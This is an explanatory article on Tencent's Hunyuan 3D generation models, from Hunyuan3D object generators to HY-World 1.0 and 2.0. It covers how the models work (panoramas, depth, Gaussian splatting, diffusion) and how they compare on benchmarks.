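# Tencent's Hunyuan world models, from the first 3D releases to HY-World 2.0

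## What a 3D world model is

HY-World 2.0 is a set of AI models from Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company, that turns a text prompt or a single picture into a 3D scene a person can explore. It also rebuilds real places in 3D from several photos or a video.

It belongs to Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models, and follows about a year and a half of releases for 3D objects, scenes and interactive video:

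- November 2024: the first open 3D models, by the account of Tencent (2025) in a press release. "Open" means that anyone can download the parameters. The Hunyuan3D series that grew from them makes single objects.
- June 2025: the paper *Hunyuan-GameCraft*, on generating interactive game video.
- July 26, 2025: *HunyuanWorld 1.0* (2025), Tencent's first generator of whole scenes. Tencent now calls it HY-World 1.0.
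- September 2025: Tencent's *HunyuanWorld-Voyager*, which turns one picture and a chosen camera path into a sequence of 3D points.
- October 2025: WorldMirror 1.0, which predicts 3D geometry from photos or video.
- December 17, 2025: *HY-World 1.5*, an interactive video model that answers to keyboard and mouse.
- April 16, 2026: HY-World 2.0, at first only the technical report and the reconstruction model. According to Tencent's *HY-World 2.0* (2026) model card, the panorama generator followed on May 11 and the remaining generation code and weights on May 18.

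### Two kinds of world model

In games and graphics, a world model produces an environment that a person or a program can move through. There are two ways to build one. To see the difference, suppose you walk down a street, pass a red door, stop at the corner and turn around.

A video world model generates each new image as you move. According to the technical report *HY-World 1.5*, for example, that model generates the next 16 frames in response to the user's actions. Once a red door on a street leaves the view, it exists only in earlier frames, which the model may or may not use. When you turn around, the model has to generate the street again from a side it has never shown.

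A 3D world model generates a scene and stores it as a 3D file before anyone explores it. Ordinary graphics software then draws the view from any position in the scene. Because the file doesn't change as you move around, a door you walked past is still there when you return.

*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video world models on almost exactly this walk. In one test, the camera moves forward from A to B, turns 180 degrees and looks back. An AI judge compared the first frame with the last and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the scene's layout was preserved. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model, averaged 0.82 when the camera returned to a view it had already shown, but 0.52 when it saw the same place from a new viewpoint. HY-WorldPlay, the model inside HY-World 1.5, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. The judge agreed less well with people on some of the new-viewpoint tasks, so the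 exact figures deserve some caution. But new viewpoints were also harder in a separate test that used image-comparison measures. In that test, six of the models were given the same recorded footage up to the turn, so they had no earlier errors of their own to build on.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *R2M-Bench*, measured returns differently. A model that barely moves the camera will produce similar frames whether or not it has kept track of the scene, so they corrected for this:

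score = (similarity on return − baseline) / (similarity of neighboring frames − baseline)

The baseline is the similarity of two ordinary frames from the same video, as far apart in time as the two visits to a place. A score of 0 means that returning to the place made no difference, and 1 means that it looked as familiar as it would have a moment later. HY-WorldPlay scored 0.485, second among seven video models. The best, at 0.706, came from the same Alibaba team that built the benchmark. WonderWorld, a system that stores its scene in 3D, reached 1.510. Scores above 1 are possible because a stored scene looks identical when the camera returns to the same position, while neighboring frames differ by a small camera movement. Gu and colleagues treat WonderWorld as a reference for near-perfect memory rather than as a competitor, which seems right because its consistency comes from storing the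 scene.

Storing a scene also has drawbacks. *HunyuanWorld 1.0* (2025) says that video-based methods offer more variety, and that 3D-based methods suffer from scarce training data and scene formats that use a lot of memory. A stored scene also takes time to make before anyone can enter it, and Tencent gave that delay as a reason for building HY-World 1.5. Storage keeps the scene the same, including its mistakes, so if the model hung the red door crooked, it will be crooked from every side.

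HY-World 2.0 is a 3D world model that contains a video generator, although Tencent's advertising contrasts it with video. According to *HY-World 2.0* (Team HY-World, 2026), a model derived from video generation produces pictures of the scene from many positions, and later stages turn them into a stored 3D representation.

### How a computer stores a scene

Every picture of a scene has a camera pose, which is the camera's position and orientation. Seven numbers can describe the pose, three for the position and four for the orientation.

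A panorama is one image that covers all directions from a fixed point, 360 degrees around and 180 degrees from straight up to straight down. Software usually stores it as a rectangle using equirectangular projection, which is also used for simple world maps. A pixel's column gives its compass direction, and its row gives its angle above or below the horizon. In a panorama 2,048 pixels wide and 1,024 high, each pixel spans about 0.18 degrees in both directions. The left and right edges meet in the real scene, and the whole top row shows a single spot overhead.

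With a panorama alone, you can turn your head but not take a step, because the image does not record how far away anything is. A depth map gives the distance to the surface at each pixel, usually measured along the camera's viewing axis. Together with the focal length, this is enough to place the pixel in space. For example, if the focal length is 500 pixels and a pixel 100 pixels to the right of the image center has a depth of 5 meters, the surface point lies 100 × 5 / 500 = 1 meter to the right of the axis. Repeating this for every pixel and keeping the colors produces a point cloud, a set of colored points in space with no surface between them.

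Surface normals give the direction the surface faces at each pixel. To compute them from depth, a program takes the vectors from a pixel's 3D point to those of its horizontal and vertical neighbors, then calculates their cross product, which is perpendicular to both. On a flat floor, all the normals point straight up. Small errors in the depth map tilt them, so normals are a sensitive check on the quality of the geometry.

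Game engines, the software that runs and displays games, mostly work with meshes, which are surfaces made of connected triangles. A character can stand on a mesh or be blocked by it, whereas a point cloud doesn't block characters and breaks up into dots at close range. But meshes need many triangles to represent thin or fuzzy things such as leaves.

### 3D Gaussian splatting

HY-World 2.0 delivers its finished scenes in 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), a format that stores a scene as many small, colored, partly transparent ellipsoids. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which needed one to five million ellipsoids for each real scene tested.

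Each ellipsoid stores a center (three numbers), a size along each of its three axes (three), a rotation (four), an opacity (one) and a color. Its opacity fades outward from the center along a bell curve, which is the Gaussian in the name. The original method uses 48 numbers for color so that it can change with the viewing direction, as it does when shiny surfaces glint. Generated scenes show almost no such effects, according to *HY-World 2.0*, so Tencent's version stores only fixed red, green and blue values, which reduces the total from 59 numbers per ellipsoid to 14.

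To find these numbers, a program starts from a rough point cloud and draws the scene from the same camera pose as a real photo. It compares the drawing with the photo, adjusts the ellipsoids to reduce the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. During this process, it also copies or splits ellipsoids where detail is missing and deletes those that have become almost invisible.

Drawing the finished scene is much quicker. The software flattens each ellipsoid onto the screen as a soft-edged blob (the "splat"), sorts the blobs by distance, and works through those that cover a given pixel from front to back. The pixel's color C is

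C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is an ellipsoid's color and α is its opacity at that pixel, which is the stored opacity times the height of the bell curve there. The factors in parentheses are the share of light that the ellipsoids in front let through.

Suppose two ellipsoids cover a pixel, a red one in front of a blue one. The red one has a stored opacity of 0.8, and the pixel lies away from its center, where the bell curve has dropped to 0.75, so α₁ = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The blue one has an opacity of 0.9 and the pixel falls exactly on its center, so α₂ = 0.9. Red contributes 0.6 and lets through 0.4 of the light from behind, so blue contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The remaining 0.04 goes to whatever lies farther back. Against black, the pixel is 0.6 red and 0.36 blue, a reddish purple. The sorting matters because in the opposite order blue would contribute 0.9 and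 red only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The software stops adding ellipsoids to the pixel when almost no light from behind can get through.

All of this is simple arithmetic that graphics chips do well. On one standard set of real scenes, Kerbl and colleagues' method rendered 134 frames per second. Mip-NeRF360, until then the leader in image quality, stores the scene in the weights of a neural network and rendered 0.06 frames per second at similar quality. Fitting a scene took about 42 minutes, compared with 48 hours for Mip-NeRF360, but each scene took up 734 megabytes rather than 8.6. Soft ellipsoids have no hard surface to walk on, so HY-World 2.0 extracts a separate mesh for collisions.

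### What a single picture leaves open

Fitting ellipsoids to photos works when there are many photos, but with only one, the problem has no unique answer. A pixel shows the direction from the camera to a surface, but not the distance. A toy car close to the camera and a real car far away can fill the same pixels, and if every size and distance in a scene doubled, the picture would not change.

A second photo from another position settles much of this, because the lines of sight from the two cameras cross at the surface. If the cameras stand side by side, 0.5 meters apart, with a focal length of 500 pixels, and a door handle shifts by 50 pixels between the photos, the handle is 500 × 0.5 / 50 = 5 meters away. Reconstruction measures a scene in this way. If the distance between the cameras is unknown, it can still recover the scene's shape, but not its overall size.

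A square picture with a 90-degree field of view covers one sixth of all directions, like one face of a cube seen from the inside. A system that starts from this picture has to invent the other five sixths of the panorama and the back of everything in the picture. Researchers can check a reconstruction against a scan of the real place, but this is a limited test of what the system invents, because a back wall may be plausible and still differ from the real one. *HY-World 2.0* acknowledges that building a scene from a single view is highly uncertain, though it reports good scores on the task.

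### Diffusion models, latent space and distillation

Diffusion models generate the parts of the scene that the input doesn't show. During training, a network receives real images with random noise added and learns to estimate the noise. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step, guided by the text prompt or input picture. Different starting noise produces a different street behind the camera, and several of these streets may fit the input equally well.

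Doing this on full-size images would take a lot of computation, so most such generators work in a latent space, a compressed form of the image. A second network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), compresses images into this form and restores them afterward. In the part of HY-World 2.0 that generates new views, the VAE reduces the image's width and height to one eighth. A picture of 768 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 96 by 64 positions, 64 times fewer, though each position holds more numbers than a pixel does. Any fine detail the VAE loses will also be missing from the 3D scene.

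Each denoising step is also a full pass through a large network, and a diffusion model commonly needs dozens of steps. Tencent used distillation, which trains a faster model to reproduce the output of a slower one, to reduce the view generator in HY-World 2.0 to four steps. Video world models depend on distillation even more because they have to generate frames as the player moves. *WorldPlay*, the paper behind HY-World 1.5, describes the usual trade-off, in which models fast enough to feel interactive tend not to keep the scene consistent, while those that do are too slow to play.

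### Why a games company wants this

Tencent's studios make games such as *Honor of Kings* and *PUBG Mobile*, which need large numbers of 3D places and objects. Lin reports in *Tencent's HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds* that the company proposes using the system to build maps, prototype levels and prepare assets early in production, but has not disclosed whether any of its games use it. Tencent says its 3D tools already cut production time for single objects from days or weeks to minutes.

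## Hunyuan3D: from text or a picture to one object

Tencent's work on 3D generation began with single objects, such as a chair, a toy or a game character. The Hunyuan3D models turn a text prompt or a picture into a mesh with a texture, an image wrapped around the mesh to give it color. Anyone can download the main versions up to 2.1. Tencent mostly offered later versions as an online service.

### Hunyuan3D 1.0: six pictures, then a shape

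Tencent released the first version with open weights in November 2024. If the user typed a text prompt, a text-to-image model first turned it into a picture. According to the technical report *Hunyuan3D 1.0* (2024), a diffusion model then generated six views of the object from a constant height, spaced 60 degrees apart around it. A second network predicted the 3D shape from these views in a single pass. The lite version took about 10 seconds and the standard version about 25, plus about 15 seconds to texture the mesh.

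Tencent compared the generated shapes with scans of real household objects. It measured the Chamfer distance, which is the average gap between points on one surface and the nearest points on the other. The standard version scored 0.175, ahead of seven other systems, the best of which scored 0.214.

None of the six views showed the object from above, so in one example a bulb of garlic came out with a flat top instead of a dent around the root. To fix this, Tencent also gave the second network the user's original picture, which in this case showed the top. The views also weren't perfectly consistent about where surfaces were, so the network had to learn to tolerate contradictions.

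### Hunyuan3D 2.0, step by step

Version 2.0 avoids that problem by generating the shape directly in 3D and using multiple views only for the texture. Tencent's *Hunyuan3D 2* (2025) model card lists three sets of weights, all released on January 21, 2025, for generating shapes, painting textures and removing lighting from the input picture. In the license notice, Tencent (2025) defined the release as the weights and the code for running them, which excludes the training code.

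The method in the technical report *Hunyuan3D 2.0* (2025) starts with a VAE that compresses shapes rather than images. A program scatters points over an object's surface and records each point's position and surface normal. If the points are spread evenly, a flat tabletop gets as many per square centimeter as the carved edge around it, and the carved detail is lost. Tencent therefore added a second batch of points concentrated on edges and corners.

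The network then selects a smaller number of well-spaced points. For each one, it combines information from the whole cloud into a vector, a list of numbers, producing up to 3,072 latent vectors. These vectors have to encode where each part of the shape is as well as what it looks like, because they have no fixed positions. In the latent space of an image, by contrast, each grid position corresponds to one patch of the picture.

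To restore the shape, a decoder predicts the signed distance at each point of a 3D grid. This is the distance to the nearest surface, with one sign for points outside the object and the other for points inside. An older algorithm, marching cubes, then finds neighboring grid points with opposite signs. If one point is 3 millimeters outside and the next is 1 millimeter inside, the surface crosses the line between them three quarters of the way from the first to the second. The algorithm joins these crossings into triangles to form a mesh.

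During training, Tencent compared predicted distances with true ones at random points, using this loss:

loss = average of (predicted distance − true distance)² + γ × KL

The KL term, weighted by γ, keeps the latent space compact and continuous. A generator needs such a space because the vectors it produces will never be exactly right, and a small error in them should cause only a small error in the shape.

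Some detail is still lost in compression. Tencent measured how well the restored shape matches the original by dividing the volume they share by the total volume they cover. Its network averaged 93.6%, against 88.4% for Direct3D, the best of three earlier methods. Direct3D used 3,072 vectors in this test, while Tencent's network used 1,024. Close to the surface, where the detail is, Tencent's network scored 89.2% and Direct3D 81.6%.

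#### From a picture to latent vectors

The next model, a diffusion transformer, produces the vectors from a picture alone. It is a diffusion model built on the same type of network as chatbots. Software first cuts out the object and centers it on a white background. An image-recognition network called DINOv2 then converts the picture into features that guide the diffusion transformer.

Tencent trained it by flow matching, a variant of diffusion. The program takes the latent vectors of a real object, x₁, and random noise, x₀, and mixes them in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

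xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

The network receives the mixture, t and the picture, and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the change from the noise to the object. For example, suppose one number is 2 in the noise and −1 in the object. When t is one third, the mixture is 1, and the correct prediction is −3.

To generate an object, the program starts from pure noise, moves a small part of the way in the predicted direction and predicts again. If the prediction were −3 at each of ten steps, a number starting at 2 would fall by 0.3 each time and end at −1. In practice the prediction changes from step to step. At the start, the noise is compatible with many shapes that fit the picture, so the network can only predict the average of the directions toward them. The decoder then turns the finished vectors into a bare mesh.

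#### Painting views that agree

The texture model first removes light and shadow from the input picture. Otherwise a shadow under a character's chin would stay there wherever the light came from in a game. The program then uses 8 to 12 viewpoints. Four are fixed, and it adds the others one at a time, each time picking the one that shows the most surface not yet covered.

A diffusion model adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion paints the object from these viewpoints. For each view, it receives maps of the mesh that give the position and surface normal at every pixel. If a rivet appears in two views, both maps give it the same 3D position. The model also shares information between views as it removes the noise:

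features = own view + λ₁ × input picture + λ₂ × other views

Each term on the right comes from an attention module, which picks out the relevant parts of an image, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The second term keeps the texture close to the user's picture. The third keeps the views consistent with each other, so that a stripe at shoulder height in one view is at the same height in the next.

Finally, another model sharpens each view, and the program projects the views onto the mesh. Small patches that no view covers, such as the inside of a fold, get an average of the surrounding colors, weighted toward the nearest ones.

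### How 2.0 compared with its rivals

For the main comparison, Tencent rendered finished objects from 2.0, the open model Trellis and three commercial models it did not name:

| Measure | Hunyuan3D 2.0 | Trellis | Commercial model 1 | Commercial model 2 | Commercial model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMD (lower is better) | 3.193 | 3.591 | 3.600 | 3.368 | 3.218 |
| FID, CLIP features (lower is better) | 49.165 | 54.639 | 55.866 | 49.744 | 51.574 |
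| FID, Inception features (lower is better) | 282.429 | 289.287 | 305.922 | 294.628 | 295.691 |
| CLIP score (higher is better) | 0.809 | 0.787 | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.799 |

CMMD and the two versions of FID use neural networks to measure how much the renderings as a group differ from a set of reference images. The CLIP score measures how well the content of a rendering matches the prompt. Version 2.0 came first on every measure, but its lead over the best rival was at most about 2.4%, and Tencent gave no margins of error.

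The results for bare shapes were more mixed. Four scores measured how well the shape matched the input picture or a caption of it. Version 2.0 led on the two that use the Uni3D network and came second on the two that use ULIP. Tencent also asked 50 volunteers to judge results for 300 inputs, without hand-picking the results. The volunteers preferred 2.0, especially for how closely it followed the picture.

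### Materials and training code in 2.1

The textures in 2.0 record only color, so bronze and brown plastic can have the same texture even though they reflect light differently. Version 2.1, which Tencent's *Hunyuan3D 2.1* (2025) project page dates to June 13, 2025, produces three images for each object. One gives the base color without lighting, and the other two show how metallic and how rough the surface is at each point. A game engine uses these images to calculate reflections as the light moves, a method called physically based rendering (PBR).

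The model has to separate surface color from glare in bright patches. Tencent trained it on pictures of the same object under different lighting and penalized differences between its outputs, according to the technical report *Hunyuan3D 2.1* (2025). Its textures were also closer to the reference images than those from 2.0, scoring 24.78 on the CLIP version of FID, where lower is better, compared with 26.44.

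Tencent released the training code and data-processing steps along with the weights, so a studio can train the model further on its own characters. Training the texture model took about 180 GPU-days, or roughly three weeks on eight GPUs, which a university lab could manage.

### Later versions are mostly a service

Also in June 2025, Tencent described a larger model, with up to 10 billion parameters, in *Hunyuan3D 2.5* (2025). The report links to the company's web service but doesn't announce a release of the model's weights. In Tencent's user study, 2.5 won 72% of the image-to-3D comparisons against three commercial models.

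The automatic scores show much less of an advantage. The reports on 2.1 and 2.5 appear to use the same test, since they give identical figures for three older models. The open 2.1 beats 2.5 on three of the test's four scores. Tencent cautioned that these metrics don't fully reflect what a model can do, probably because the test reduces each mesh to 8,192 points, too few to capture the fine detail that 2.5 was built to add. The remaining evidence in favor of 2.5 is pictures and a study by its own developer.

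Several more models followed:

- Hunyuan3D-PolyGen generates the faces of a mesh one after another, instead of extracting them from a grid. AI News' *Tencent Hunyuan3D-PolyGen* says it can produce both triangles and four-sided faces, which helps when artists move objects between programs.
- Hunyuan3D 3.0 works at a resolution of 1,536 steps along each side of a cube, about 3.6 billion cells. Notebookcheck's *Tencent's new Hunyuan 3D 3.0 brings realistic AI model generation to developers* describes it as free to use online, with an open release only planned. In November 2025, Tencent launched its 3D service worldwide with 20 free generations a day.
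- Hunyuan3D-Omni, from September 2025, gives users closer control over the result. Tencent had announced it as an open model.
- Hunyuan3D 3.1 dates from 2026. In *CoLa3D* (2026), a paper on splitting 3D objects into parts, the only reference for it is the address of Tencent's web service.
- *Hunyuan3D-Buffalo 1.0* (2026), from August, combines a language model with a diffusion model so that users can also edit objects or generate single parts through written instructions. Tencent gives a GitHub page for it, though that alone doesn't establish that the weights are available.

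The newest version is Hy3D 3.6, released on November 27, 2026. It compresses shape and texture into a shared form, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026). Developers can use it through Tencent's cloud, and the public gets five free generations a day. The article doesn't mention downloadable weights.

Users can supply one to eight pictures. *腾讯WorkRally首批接入混元Hy3D 3.6* (2026), on the Chinese news site 中华网 (China.com), describes an antique cannon made from one drawing, in which the model had to invent the far side of the barrel and carriage. Two characters made from eight pictures each had almost 2 million triangles. That is a lot for a game, and another article on the site, *腾讯混元发布 Hy3D 3.6* (2026), presents the output as a draft for artists to rebuild with a cleaner mesh. It also reports that several hundred artists and modelers, all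 working for Tencent, rated 3.6 clearly above its competitors in a blind test, but it gives no scores.

According to Tencent, its open 3D models had passed 3 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, by November 26, 2025. On November 27, 2026, 中华网 reported a total of more than 6.53 million downloads for the series. Version 2.0 alone had 84,421 downloads in a month as of June 2026, almost a year and a half after its release. One person or automated program can download a model many times, so the number of users is probably much smaller. The counts also leave out users of the hosted versions. More than 150 companies in mainland China, including the 3D-printer maker Bambu Lab, had connected to those versions by November 2025.

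### Why an object generator can't make a scene

Before Hunyuan3D 2.0 receives a photo, software tries to cut out one object and paints everything else white. In a photo of a street, this includes the sky and the hills behind the houses. Keeping the background wouldn't let the model reproduce the sky, because the model represents everything as a surface with an inside and an outside, which the sky doesn't have.

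You could generate a door, a lamp and a parked car separately, but you would still have to arrange them. Tencent scaled every training object to fill the same cube, so a teacup and a truck come out the same size, with no indication of where either belongs.

Treating a whole street as one large object would lose too much detail. Version 3.0 uses a grid with 1,536 steps along each side, so a statue 2 meters tall gets a grid point about every 1.3 millimeters. On a street 100 meters long, the points would be about 6.5 centimeters apart, which is too coarse to capture a door handle.

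Training data is also scarce. When Tencent built version 1.0, the largest 3D collection had about 10 million objects, far fewer than the number of images available for training image generators, and the team removed complex scenes from its own training set. Tencent trained version 2.1 on just over 100,000 shapes and 70,000 textured objects. *Omni123* (2026) tries to compensate for the continuing shortage by training one model to generate both images and 3D objects. Tencent's first scene generator, HY-World 1.0, starts from a panorama, which an image model can produce, and places separately generated objects inside the scene.

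## HY-World 1.0: the first scene generator

HY-World 1.0, which Tencent released on July 26, 2025, gets around the shortage of 3D training data by doing most of its processing in 2D. An image model generates a panorama of the whole scene. Other models then separate the panorama into layers and estimate how far away everything is. The software turns the layers into meshes only in the last step.

*HunyuanWorld 1.0* illustrates the process with a burning island between two mountain peaks. The steps below follow this scene, with made-up distances to show the arithmetic.

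### From a prompt or picture to a panorama

If the user types a prompt, a language model translates it from Chinese where necessary and adds detail, so that it resembles the captions in the training data. A diffusion transformer called Panorama-DiT then generates the panorama from this longer description.

A picture needs more preparation, because the program has to work out which part of the panorama it fills. Another model estimates the camera's focal length, which makes it possible to convert each pixel's position into a direction. For a pixel level with the center of the picture, the formula is

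angle = arctan(pixels from the center / focal length in pixels)

With a focal length of 500 pixels, a point 500 pixels right of the picture's center lies 45 degrees to the right. In a panorama 2,048 pixels wide, that point goes 256 pixels right of the middle. If the model wrongly estimated the focal length at 1,000 pixels, the same point would land at about 27 degrees, and the picture would fill too little of the panorama. Once the picture is in place, Panorama-DiT generates everything around it.

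Panorama-DiT also receives a description of the scene. An ordinary caption for a picture of a statue would probably mention the statue, and the model might then add more statues behind the camera. To prevent this, Tencent uses a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) to list the prominent objects to leave out of the rest of the panorama. The same model then describes a complete scene that extends beyond the picture.

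The left and right edges of the panorama also have to match. While removing the noise, the program extends the image past each edge with content from the opposite side and gradually blends the two. Tencent shifted the training panoramas up or down at random so that the model could handle different viewpoints.

The training panoramas came from commercial sources, public downloads and scenes that Tencent rendered in the game engine Unreal. Software filtered out panoramas with watermarks, distortion or low resolution. Human annotators then removed those with visible seams, cramped spaces, repeated objects or deformed people.

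### Separating the panorama into layers

At this point the user could turn to look at the burning island and the peaks, but couldn't move toward them. HY-World 1.0 then divides the panorama into a sky layer, a background layer and one or more layers of foreground objects. Game artists build scenes in much the same way, with a sky dome, terrain and separate objects.

A vision-language model identifies the objects that a user might want to interact with. Grounding DINO, an object detector, draws a box around each one, and another model, ZIM, marks its exact pixels. A car that crosses the panorama's edge would look like two half cars, so the program extends the image past the edge before detection and merges the pieces afterward. In the released code, users can also name the objects themselves. One sample command in the *HunyuanWorld 1.0* repository assigns stones to the first foreground layer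 and trees to the second.

In the example, the island goes into the foreground. Removing it leaves a hole in the panorama, which a version of Panorama-DiT fills with terrain and sky. Tencent trained this version on sets of three images: a panorama with an object, a mask marking the object, and the same panorama without it. If there are several foreground layers, the program removes them one at a time, filling the hole each one leaves. Finally, it removes the terrain, and a model trained on images of skies completes the sky.

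### Putting the layers at the right distance

A depth model first estimates the distance to everything in the original panorama, including the island, and then estimates distances separately for each filled-in layer. These estimates can disagree because a single image doesn't determine the overall scale. Suppose the first estimate puts the island at 60 meters and the two peaks at 100 and 120. With the island removed, the model might put the peaks at 50 and 60 meters and the newly painted slope behind the island at 45, which would place the slope in front of the island.

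The peaks appear in both images, so the program can use them to align the two estimates. In its simplest form, this means multiplying the new depths by the factor s that minimizes

sum over shared pixels of (s × new depth − original depth)²

Here s = 2 fits both peaks exactly and moves the slope to 90 meters, behind the island. For the sky, the program uses a constant depth, slightly beyond the farthest point in any other layer, rather than an estimate.

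### From layers to meshes

Each pixel now has a direction and a distance, which together give a point in space. If θ is the angle to the right of straight ahead, φ is the angle above the horizon and d is the distance along the line of sight, the point's coordinates are

x = d cos φ sin θ, y = d sin φ, z = d cos φ cos θ

A pixel on the horizon, 30 degrees to the right and 60 meters away, lies 30 meters to the right and about 52 meters ahead. The program joins neighboring points into triangles, forming a sheet around the viewer with the image on it. For the background layer, it first compresses extreme depth values so that a few bad estimates don't distort the terrain.

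The program can make foreground objects in two ways. It can turn the island into a sheet like the background, which is simple but gives it no far side. Or it can cut out the picture of the island and give it to one of the Hunyuan3D models, which generates a complete object. An automatic step then places the object in the scene, taking the layout into account.

The sky can also be a mesh, or an HDRI, an image that records a much wider range of brightness than an ordinary picture. A game engine can use an HDRI sky to light the terrain and objects. Tencent also supports 3D Gaussian splatting as an alternative to meshes.

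The meshes for a whole scene are large. For offline use, Tencent simplifies the geometry, which takes a long time but reduces the meshes' size by 80%. For the web, it uses the Draco compression format, which reduces their size by 90%.

Because the foreground objects are separate, a user can move, turn or resize the island and see the painted slope behind it instead of a hole. A physics engine can also make a separate rock fall, roll or hit something, which it can't do with a rock that is part of the terrain mesh. Tencent says Unity and Unreal can import the scenes. It lists physics and object editing as applications but didn't measure how well the objects behave. Complete objects from Hunyuan3D should suit both uses better than sheets, which look wrong when turned around.

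### The open version and 1.0-Lite

Tencent built the open version on Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. The download consists of four small add-ons to Flux. Two generate panoramas, one from text and one from a picture, and the other two fill in the scene and the sky. The sky add-on is 120 megabytes and the others are 478 megabytes each. Tencent says the method is easy to adapt to other image generators, including its own. Users run one command to make the panorama and a second to turn it into a 3D scene, which they can open in a web browser.

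The original version needed a lot of graphics memory. ETV Bharat's *China's Tencent Launches AI Model That Lets You Create 3D World* quotes an early user, Kyle Easterly, who generated a scene of a wildfire near a small Alaskan town. Generating it took a few minutes and used about 33 gigabytes of memory at its peak, more than most gaming graphics cards have.

In August 2025, Tencent released 1.0-Lite, a faster version for consumer hardware. It needs less than 17 gigabytes of graphics memory, about 35% less than the original, according to The Decoder's *Tencent releases "Hunyuan World Model 1.0-Lite"* (2025). These figures imply that the original used about 26 gigabytes, less than Easterly reported, perhaps because the settings were different.

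### Tencent's own tests

Tencent tested panoramas and finished 3D scenes separately, generating each from text and from pictures. The pictures came from users, the startup World Labs, and Tanks and Temples, a standard set of real scenes. Tencent crowdsourced the text prompts.

No correct answer exists for an invented scene, so Tencent measured image quality and the match with the input. BRISQUE and NIQE detect statistical signs of distortion such as blur and noise. Q-Align uses a vision-language model to rate quality. The CLIP score covers the match with the prompt or picture. In the table, each cell gives the score for HY-World 1.0 first, followed by the best score from any rival:

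| Task | BRISQUE (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) | Q-Align (higher is better) | CLIP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture to panorama | 45.2 / 47.7 | 5.8 / 7.0 | 4.3 / 2.7 | 85.1 / 80.8 |
| Text to panorama | 40.8 / 47.9 | 5.8 / 6.5 | 4.4 / 3.7 | 24.3 / 21.5 |
| Picture to 3D scene | 36.2 / 45.2 | 4.6 / 6.3 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 84.5 / 83.3 |
| Text to 3D scene | 34.6 / 35.3 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 4.2 / 3.9 | 24.0 / 23.5 |

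For panoramas, HY-World 1.0 was compared with Diffusion360 and MVDiffusion, and also with PanFusion and LayerPano3D when the input was text. For 3D scenes, it was compared with WonderJourney and DimensionX when the input was an image, and with LayerPano3D and Director3D when the input was text. It came first in all 16 comparisons. Its lead was smallest for 3D scenes made from text, where LayerPano3D, which also builds scenes from layered panoramas, was close behind on image quality.

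To test HY-World 1.0's 3D scenes, Tencent rendered seven views of each scene made from a picture, at 15-degree intervals from 0 to 90 degrees, and six views of each scene made from text, spaced 60 degrees apart. Tencent describes these views only by their direction and doesn't mention moving the camera away from the center. A camera that only turns captures little more than the original panorama, so its views hardly test the depth estimates or what lies behind the objects.

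DimensionX had a harder task because its camera moved along a 90-degree orbit and had to show the scene from new positions. The metrics also don't measure geometry, although the repository presents the results as evidence of better geometric consistency.

### What other researchers found

Later comparisons by other groups mostly cover the panorama generator. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gimbal360*, tested it on 10,000 images, half of them indoors and half outdoors, against two other open systems built on Flux and their own new one. They measured FID, with real or rendered panoramas as the reference, and a seam score that measures how visibly the left and right edges fail to match. Lower is better for both:

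| System | FID, indoors | FID, outdoors | Seam score, indoors | Seam score, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HY-World 1.0 | 29.23 | 41.37 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| WorldGen | 27.43 | 39.78 | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| DiT360 | 38.43 | 55.17 | 3.76 | 2.08 |
| Gimbal360 | 15.92 | 23.78 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

HY-World 1.0 was slightly behind WorldGen on FID, but its seams were less visible indoors, so blending the edges seems to work fairly well. Gimbal360 was far ahead of both. Some of the outdoor test images came from a collection that also supplied training data for Gimbal360, which may have helped it outdoors, but its lead indoors was just as large.

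Lu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how HY-World 1.0 places the input picture. They found that it uses fixed viewing parameters, which bends walls and other straight structures around the picture when the real camera had a different view. This doesn't quite match Tencent's paper, which says a model estimates the focal length for each picture. A correct focal length still doesn't show whether the photographer tilted the camera. If the camera was pointed up at a tower and the program treats the picture as level, the surrounding buildings have to join up with lines that run in the wrong directions.

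With text input, HY-World 1.0 has fallen further behind. *SHERPA* (2026) reports an FID of 63.30 for it, compared with 32.67 for DiT360, which came out in October 2025. *Enhancing In-context Panoramic Generation via Geometric-aware Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar gap, 76.75 against 42.88. Both studies use Matterport, a collection of panoramas of real interiors that DiT360 also used. FID is lower, and so better, when the output resembles the reference images, so using Matterport probably put HY-World 1.0 at a disadvantage because it has a broader range of scenes and styles.

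That may not explain everything, since DiT360 also scored far better on BRISQUE (10.25 against 39.12), which uses no reference images. The two systems followed the prompt about equally well, and *SHERPA* puts HY-World 1.0 slightly ahead.

In *One2Scene*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose HY-World 1.0's panorama generator as the first stage of their own scene generator because it handles many kinds of pictures well. Views from the center of a panorama weren't enough for a scene that people could explore, so they trained another model to generate views from new positions.

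### How far you can walk

Tencent calls the scenes "explorable," but The Decoder described them as interactive 360-degree panoramas in which users can look around with little room to move. Easterly reported that he could walk around only a small circle in the middle of the Alaskan town. Tencent acknowledges in its paper that hidden areas and limited range remain problems after layering.

The cause is that all the information comes from one viewpoint. Suppose a rock stands 5 meters from the camera, and a cliff 50 meters away is visible just to the right of it. In the panorama, the last pixel of the rock and the first pixel of the cliff are neighbors. If the camera moves s meters to the right, both shift to the left, but the rock shifts more because it is closer. This opens a gap between them:

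gap = arctan(s / 5) − arctan(s / 50)

After a step of 1 meter, the gap is about 10 degrees wide, or 58 pixels in a panorama 2,048 pixels across. After 3 meters, it is more than 27 degrees wide. The panorama has no image data to fill it. If the mesh is a single sheet, the triangles between the rock and the cliff stretch across the gap and smear the colors of two neighboring pixels over it. If the program cuts the sheet at the edge of the rock, the user sees a hole.

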